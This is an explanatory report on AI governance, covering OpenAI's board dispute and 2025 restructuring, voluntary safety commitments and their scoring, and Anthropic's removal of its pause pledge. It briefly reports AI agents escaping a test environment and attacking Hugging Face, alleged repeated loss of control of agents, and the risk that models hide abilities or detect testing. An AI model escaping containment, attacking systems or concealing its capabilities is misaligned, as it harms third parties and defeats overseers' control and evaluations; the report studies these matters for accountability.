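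Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine four days later. They relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. The review found that Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. Taylor and Summers added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. Kachwala (2024) noted in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* that the new board nonetheless agreed with its critics that AI needs effective regulation.

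The reply answers the suggestion that a safety emergency forced Altman out, but it does much less to answer the charge that he misled the board, because the concerns that the WilmerHale review ruled out do not include statements to directors. Altman's openness with a new board, after the old one had fired him, is also weak evidence of how he had treated the old one. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision to fire him, while Taylor and Summers had their seats because that decision was reversed.

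One company's failure does not prove that every form of self-governance will fail. Anthropic, for instance, has a different structure, in which a Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect members of its board. But Toner and McCauley's argument applies to the board of any company that needs outside money and whose staff own valuable stakes in it. McCauley had once been more hopeful, and testified in 2026 that she was "cautiously optimistic" when she joined OpenAI's board in 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

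### The 2025 restructuring

In September 2024, news broke that Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* recounts. Investors had a strong interest in the change. SoftBank later agreed to invest $40 billion, half of which depended on a restructuring that lifted the cap on returns.

This time officials outside the company had power over the outcome. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, in this case all of humanity. Kathy Jennings, who held that office, began a review in October 2024 and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees the decision followed talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The new investment gave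 the two states leverage, because OpenAI could not collect all of it if they objected.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation. The Foundation received a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns and ended the nonprofit's claim to all returns above it.

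Jennings listed the terms she had obtained in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta signed a more detailed agreement, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main terms were these:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, through a special class of share called Class N.
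- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year the Foundation had to have one more director who served only the nonprofit.
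- California receives 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own power over the board.

The new rule that directors consider only the mission is in one respect narrower than the old one. It applies only to safety and security, while the 2019 agreement put the mission ahead of profit in all decisions. A decision about how fast to grow might affect safety without counting as a safety decision, and the new agreement does not specify who would determine whether it counts.

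The Foundation can also give up its Class N shares, and with them its control, if its own board chooses. California could use the notice period to investigate, but it has no automatic veto and would have to go to court to stop the change. However, the Foundation's control does not depend on its stake in the company. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% and still choose the board. Selling would reduce a conflict of interest, since the Foundation's wealth now rises with the company's share price. By December 2026 that wealth had reached $167 billion and made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

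Opponents of the restructuring disagreed about what the states had won. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result a "substantial improvement" on the original plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal was arguably one such attempt, and its failure supports Weissman's point.

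### The conditions in 2026

OpenAI met the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director about six weeks early. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee who had advised the US government, to its board and safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the deal published a year after it. They argue that people trying to raise the company's value cannot also hold it to a charitable mission. But the agreement allows this overlap and requires only that directors on both boards take annual training on their duties.

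The promise to help a safer rival has become less certain. OpenAI left it out of the new principles it published in April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported, but the California agreement still requires the company to publish the 2018 charter, which contains the promise. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, also reported that the word "safely" disappeared from the mission statement with the restructuring. This is weaker evidence of a change of purpose than it looks, because the one-sentence mission in the 2018 charter did not contain the word either.

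The safety committee's power to halt a release has had no clear public test. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI presented this as its own choice. A harder test would be for the committee to oppose a release the company wanted.

The most serious failure of the year involved models that OpenAI had not released. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. The power to halt releases could not have prevented the attack. But the committee's authority also covers safety practices during development, so either it did not know how weak the test environment was or it did not get the problem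 fixed.

California and Delaware, which had both let the restructuring go ahead, opened investigations. California served a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware served one too, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). On 16 November California sued the company and the Foundation (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026).

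The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly put growth ahead of safety and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Bonta brought the case under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the court may never decide whether OpenAI kept the 2025 agreement, in which it promised regular meetings and timely information about its operations. Bonta now accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

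## What companies promised governments and what they did, 2023 to 2025

The promises that AI companies made to national governments in 2023 and 2024 were voluntary. The governments gave themselves no power to take a company to court for breaking them, as California could if OpenAI broke their 2025 agreement. The promises are still a useful test of the charge that AI safety advocates are naive, because the companies signed public texts and several groups of researchers later checked what the companies had done.

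### Eight promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced an agreement with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to:

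- have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, such as help with biological weapons or hacking (red-teaming)
- share information about risks with governments and with each other
- protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a model, from hackers and insiders
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people tell whether audio or images come from AI, for example with watermarks
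- publish reports on what major new models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these promises are easy to check, such as paying outsiders who report flaws in a company's AI systems. Others are so broad that almost any activity would count, such as the promise to advance privacy and protect children. The White House did not specify how much testing was enough. Most of the commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company could have released another model as capable as GPT-4 without breaking them. The September version instead compared new models with the company's own most advanced model. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated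 Press report, noted that the commitments mentioned third-party oversight without detailing who would do it or who would hold the companies accountable.

The administration wanted promises because it could get them immediately. It was preparing an executive order and hoped that Congress would pass a law, but it asked the companies "to take steps now", in the words of the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The law firm DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) likewise said that binding rules would take time and that the promises offered some accountability until then. The companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect.

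Those federal regulations did not arrive. Biden issued an executive order, which President Trump later rescinded. Congress had still passed no law to replace the promises when the White House asked companies for a new set of voluntary commitments in September 2026. Someone who accepted the 2023 promises as a stopgap could have been right about the companies but wrong to expect Congress to pass a law.

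### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the White House's wording. They searched company blog posts, technical reports and policies, and used an AI search tool to find more. They ignored leaks and news reports, so each company's score depended on what it had chosen to publish. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague.

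The score for the promise to protect model weights, for example, depended on three indicators: security practices designed for model weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Anthropic earned the first point by describing specific measures, such as controls that require two people. It earned the second because its RSP indicated that it had an insider-risk programme. It missed the third because it had described tools for managing access without saying that they restricted access to the weights, so it scored two out of three, or 67%. Google earned only the point for limiting access. Apple scored zero because it had described the security of its cloud computing system but not of its model weights.

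Across all 30 indicators, OpenAI came first with 25 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The average score was 53%.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. (The paper also gives 23%, which results from giving Palantir full marks instead of zero.) They averaged 34% on rewards for reporting flaws and 35% on red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every type of risk on the White House's list, and only they had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

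The highest average score, 92% for labelling AI-generated content, is inflated because half the companies made no models that produce audio or images and automatically received full marks. The other half averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they already had a commercial reason to advertise them.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues doubt that two extra months explain the difference, and suggest that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better. Six of the first seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and those six scored highest. Inflection, the seventh, scored 37%, below the September group's average. Wang and colleagues gave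 companies up to two points for membership, which they treated as evidence of information sharing, but this explains only a small part of the gap between members (74%) and non-members (41%).

The study's main limitation is that companies scored the same whether they did nothing or acted without disclosing it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reasons to keep security details secret, so the low scores for securing model weights don't prove that security was poor. Still, at least one company was able to disclose something for each of the three indicators.

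Other scores may be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for constructive steps even when their other conduct worked against those steps. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

High scores also do not show that the promises changed anything, since OpenAI might have done most of the same things without signing. King and Lenox compared chemical makers that had signed a pledge with those that had not over time, but Wang and colleagues could not do the same because they scored only signatories, and only once.

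### The Seoul commitments

Britain also relied on promises. At its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). When the magazine asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, given this problem, it replied that the agreements just reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

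On 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 organisations had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The others included Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. Four more companies joined later.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, went further than the White House commitments, which included no promise to hold back a model. Each company promised to set in advance the level of severe risk it considered intolerable, explain how it would stay below that level, and publish the result as a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. If it could not keep the risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

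But each company set its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". It could withhold sensitive commercial information, and it could change its approach if it published its reasons. The text did not appoint an outside body to decide whether a company had crossed a threshold.

Only ten of the original 16 companies had published a framework by December 2025, so at most ten can have met the deadline of 10 February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists these ten in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), along with Magic and Nvidia, which joined later. METR's earlier index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that xAI at first had only a draft. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab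 Emirates had published no framework.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had stricter criteria. Nine days after the deadline, it announced that ten of the 16 companies had not fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, according to its press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025).

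### How outsiders have rated the frameworks

Publishing a framework is easier than writing one that constrains the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, one of the 12. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores were likely, because older industries developed these practices over decades.

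The frameworks' wording is a more serious problem. Most used phrases like "may consider" pausing for important decisions, which commit a company to very little. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audits. Some companies had also weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining why, although they had promised in Seoul to publish their reasons.

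A company that writes its own rule can also change it, as xAI did. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. xAI had also promised to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers usually report them.

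Seven experts graded nine companies for the newest ratings, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The table compares the index's grades for safety frameworks with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025) and with SaferAI's scores.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
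| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | No framework | D- | D- |
| Alibaba | No framework | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F |
| Mistral | No framework | Not graded | F |

The institute campaigns on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". Readers who think the danger is smaller might give the companies higher grades. But SaferAI used a different method and also ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest, with Anthropic slightly ahead.

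Anthropic's grade rose even though the company had dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally from its RSP in February 2026. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also found Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with clear definitions, risk tiers and outside reviews of its risk reports, which probably explains the higher grade. A single grade can therefore hide that a company has weakened its most important promise while describing its procedures more fully.

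Future of Life Institute reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause commitments too. They objected to a condition they saw in all the developers' frameworks, which lets a company relax its rules if competitors do not follow similar ones. This protects a careful company from falling behind a reckless one, but it also lets companies use a competitor's weaker rules to justify weakening their own. In 2025, before Anthropic's 2026 change, SaferAI's researchers found several companies measuring risk relative to competitors.

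### Promises without a monitor

Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI made perhaps the best case for the Seoul commitments when they came out. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), he predicted that they would speed up the creation of shared standards, help the public judge individual companies and inform policy.

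His prediction about policy has held up best. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to produce safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs. Lawmakers could build on documents that companies had already written. That would have been harder if governments had asked companies for nothing until a law was in place. The public can also judge companies better now. For example, graders could compare xAI's final framework with its draft only because the company had published both.

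There is less evidence of shared standards. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. If the race to the top were working well, companies would have copied more of each other's best practices into their frameworks. But the frameworks were still new in 2025, and Meta's improved grade in 2026 suggests that some learning continues.

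The case for promises is weakest on enforcement. Wang and colleagues found that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor the companies' actions or inform the public about them. After Seoul, companies were supposed to report on themselves, and nonprofits tracked their compliance. The nonprofits could usually see only what companies chose to disclose, and they could not penalize them. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in July 2026, 17 months after the deadline.

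Some supporters expected these limits. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". The charge of naivety fits him less well than it fits the officials who, when asked about one unkept promise, pointed to a newer one.

Governments could have monitored the companies without passing a law. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publicly report, six months after signing, what they have done to meet each commitment. They also want each commitment to specify what evidence would show that a company had kept it, and to suit the company's business, since rules on model weights make little sense for a company that doesn't develop models. The White House partly followed this approach in 2024, when it gave Meta and Microsoft different voluntary commitments on sexual images made or shared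 without consent.

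## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its removal, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first framework of its kind, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit asked other companies for something similar. The RSP went further than the White House commitments Anthropic had signed that July because it included a promise to pause, which Anthropic removed in February 2026.

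### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic's policy required a specific set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, or ASL, for any model that reached a certain level of dangerous capability, called a capability threshold. For example, if tests showed that a new model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the model would need ASL-3 safeguards. These include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and better protection against theft of the model's weights. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

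The promise kept its strong wording for more than two years. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised that the company would not train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But Anthropic had described only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. The promise was therefore vaguest for the most dangerous models, which were the most likely to require a pause.

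When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it said it had hoped the original would make its own staff build safeguards faster, because launches would depend on them. It had also hoped that other companies would copy the policy and that lawmakers might draw on it. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act. The company knew it probably couldn't provide the safeguards for the highest levels alone, but it hoped that by then the danger would be clear to the world and governments would help.

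The policy also had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through its versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe by developing AI recklessly. From October 2024 it could also loosen them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation. This change, which Anthropic put in a footnote, made its promise to pause conditional on what rivals did.

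### What the policy did before 2026

The policy had some effect on what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. According to a TIME report described in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, Anthropic's evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate filters to meet its standard. It also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP.

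That same month, Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 security standard for the first time, and it relaxed the standard. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly, that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting past the filters, which didn't require stealing the model.

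Anthropic had also broken some of its smaller rules. In the version history on its website, Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses it found when it reviewed the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush them. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its breaches, which few companies do, but it wrote the rules, judged the breaches and changed the testing interval itself.

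By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to a more important threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks from the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, and two weeks later it removed the threshold.

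### What Anthropic removed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the company's promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The policy instead distinguishes between what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

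| What AI systems could do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 safeguards or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Apply safeguards of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
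| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the models' abilities, its monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Do research fast enough to fit two years of AI progress into one | Research better security, keep and analyse logs of AI development, test its models' behaviour, and publish the results | Make a strong argument that covers attacks by states, misuse by the developer's own staff and chief executive, and dangerous goals in the models |

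Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage, so removing the pledge to pause matters most for the other two dangers. On one of these, models that speed up research, Anthropic says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry and that it cannot guarantee safety alone.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, point out that the change affects future models and that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict requirements and could relax them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from looser requirements and tightens them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

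### When Anthropic would still delay

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic describes two situations in which it would still delay development and release. Both involve "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.
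- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument. It would delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

Neither covers a close race in which one serious competitor is careless. Anthropic thought such a situation likely enough to rewrite the policy for it. Uncertainty also makes a delay less likely, because companies keep their unreleased models secret and Anthropic must delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about them. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not to delay.

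In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. It did so in November 2026, when Amodei announced a delay in training its next model. But because such pauses are optional, outsiders cannot hold the company to them.

### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving its safety work. The company says it will openly grade itself against these goals, but that they are "not hard commitments". It will also try not to weaken a goal just because it has failed to reach it.

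Some of the goals are easy to meet. By April Anthropic had met its goal of launching ambitious security research projects, which required only that it start them. Other goals give outsiders more to judge. In February the company set a target of finding ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the target in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with outsiders' findings from April to September. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had published the test in advance.

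The second new requirement is a Risk Report every three to six months. It must cover every publicly available model and any internal model that does large-scale research without human help. Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It must also disclose any significant risk it thinks its models pose, even if rivals' models make the additional danger small. Williams and Freund write that no other frontier AI company gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

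The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was fairly open about the company's doubts. Anthropic judged it only "somewhat unlikely" that its training methods had given its models widespread harmful goals that nobody had detected, although other evidence lowered this to "very unlikely". It also warned that models might hide their abilities better, or notice more often that they were being tested, than it believed. Anthropic can admit more under its new policy because admitting danger has less serious consequences than under the old one, when it could have forced the company to pause.

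The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks of other companies' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The company must seek an outside review only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will mostly be assessing its own work.

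Anthropic has sought more review than this minimum. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, studied a private version of part of the August report and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a related study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

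Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold for speeding up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this decision on its overall progress and the models it expected to build. Anthropic was uncertain, but did not think that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, met the threshold. The two statements are consistent, but they show how much discretion Anthropic has in deciding when it has met a threshold.

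Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.1 clarified that the research threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, not to how much each researcher gets done. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which took some control from management. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's policy page (2026), updated in December, lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as the latest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix on competitors.

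Anthropic also wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. Keeping the two documents separate lets the company promise more in the RSP than the law requires. It also means that a regulator checking the compliance framework is not checking the RSP.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic defends the change by citing a collective action problem, in which no company can get the safety it wants unless others act too. If one company stopped to improve its safeguards while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. One executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

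The company gave two further reasons to doubt that a pause would persuade anyone: the US government had become more interested in competition than in safety, and the evidence of danger was unclear. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but it couldn't show that they were dangerous either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

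Some safeguards may also be beyond any one company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A company that promised to wait for such security might wait for years.

An example with invented numbers shows when the argument works. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 6% if every company races, 2% if they all pause, and 8% if only the careful company pauses. The last figure is the highest because the careful company loses its influence while its rivals continue. Let *q* be the probability that the rivals match a pause. The risk after the careful company pauses is then:

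2*q* + 8(1 − *q*) = 8 − 6*q* (in %)

If the company keeps racing, the risk is 6%. If it pauses, the risk is (8 − 6*q*)%, where *q* is the chance that rivals will follow, so pausing is safer only if *q* is above one third. If the chance is 10%, a pause raises the risk to 7.4%. If it is 50%, a pause lowers the risk to 5%.

The result depends heavily on the three starting figures. The probability at which pausing and racing are equally risky is the risk of a lone pause minus the risk of racing, divided by the difference in risk between a lone pause and a joint one.

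| Assumption | All race | All pause | Only the careful company pauses | Chance of matching needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 6% | 2% | 8% | Above 33% |
| The careful company has little influence | 6% | 2% | 6.5% | Above 11% |
| The careful company has great influence | 6% | 2% | 12% | Above 60% |
| A joint pause achieves little | 6% | 5% | 8% | Above 67% |
| The careful company was speeding up the race | 6% | 2% | 5% | None |

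In the last case, the company should pause even if nobody follows. That case is plausible, since Amodei himself says that a company in the lead accelerates the field. The race-to-the-top theory assumes instead that a lone pause by Anthropic would leave the world less safe.

The length of the pause also matters, because a company that stops for only a few weeks may lose little of its influence. If a short lone pause raised the risk only from 6% to 6.1%, and a joint pause still lowered it to 2%, a 3% chance that others would join would be enough to justify pausing. The argument against stopping for years therefore doesn't necessarily apply to stopping for a month, though short pauses may achieve less even when everyone joins.

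A pause might also change the odds that others would match it. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act. Anthropic's experience with unclear evidence suggests that governments might have ignored it. Neither view has been tested, and they imply very different values for *q*.

A safer option in the example is to promise to pause if the rivals do. If they refuse, everyone races and the risk stays at 6%. If they agree, it falls to 2%. The promise can't increase the risk here, however unlikely the rivals are to accept. An unconditional pause is better only if going first makes them much more likely to follow. The appendix on competitors also makes a conditional commitment, but it commits Anthropic to matching safeguards that rivals already have and contains no offer to pause together.

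The calculation leaves out the benefits that a pause would delay, which Anthropic counts in its decisions. It also leaves out the moral view that a company should not impose a serious risk on people just because someone else would.

Anthropic's managers choose the actual inputs, and the board and the Trust approve them when the comparison with rivals matters most. The company earns more if it concludes that pausing alone is dangerous and that rivals would not follow. Its managers could sincerely believe both conclusions and still be wrong in the company's favour. An outside reviewer could challenge their estimates, but nobody has the data to settle whether they are right.

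### Whether the pledge was ever a constraint

Some AI safety advocates concluded that Anthropic had never made a real promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, was its main defender. In the comments on his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic objected that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". The critic also recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had told him to hold it accountable.

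Karnofsky accepted part of this complaint. He wrote that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause on its own, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He said, though, that he had always expected large changes to such a new kind of policy, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. But in an earlier post, *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to the company's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic through her.

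The timing supports the critics. Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher threshold just as it was becoming hard to deny that a model had crossed it. The research threshold that the company said it had met in November was also close to one in the old policy. Crossing that older threshold would have required safeguards that Anthropic had not fully defined, and without them the company would have had to pause or use its escape clause. Anthropic was open about the timing, warning in February that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels. But it removed the pledge about nine months before the pledge might have forced it to pause.

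The policy constrained Anthropic somewhat. The company spent money and staff time on the ASL-3 filters, which it still promises to maintain. The policy seems to have worked when Anthropic could meet a requirement and was willing to spend what that took, but it is not known to have stopped the company from training or releasing a model.

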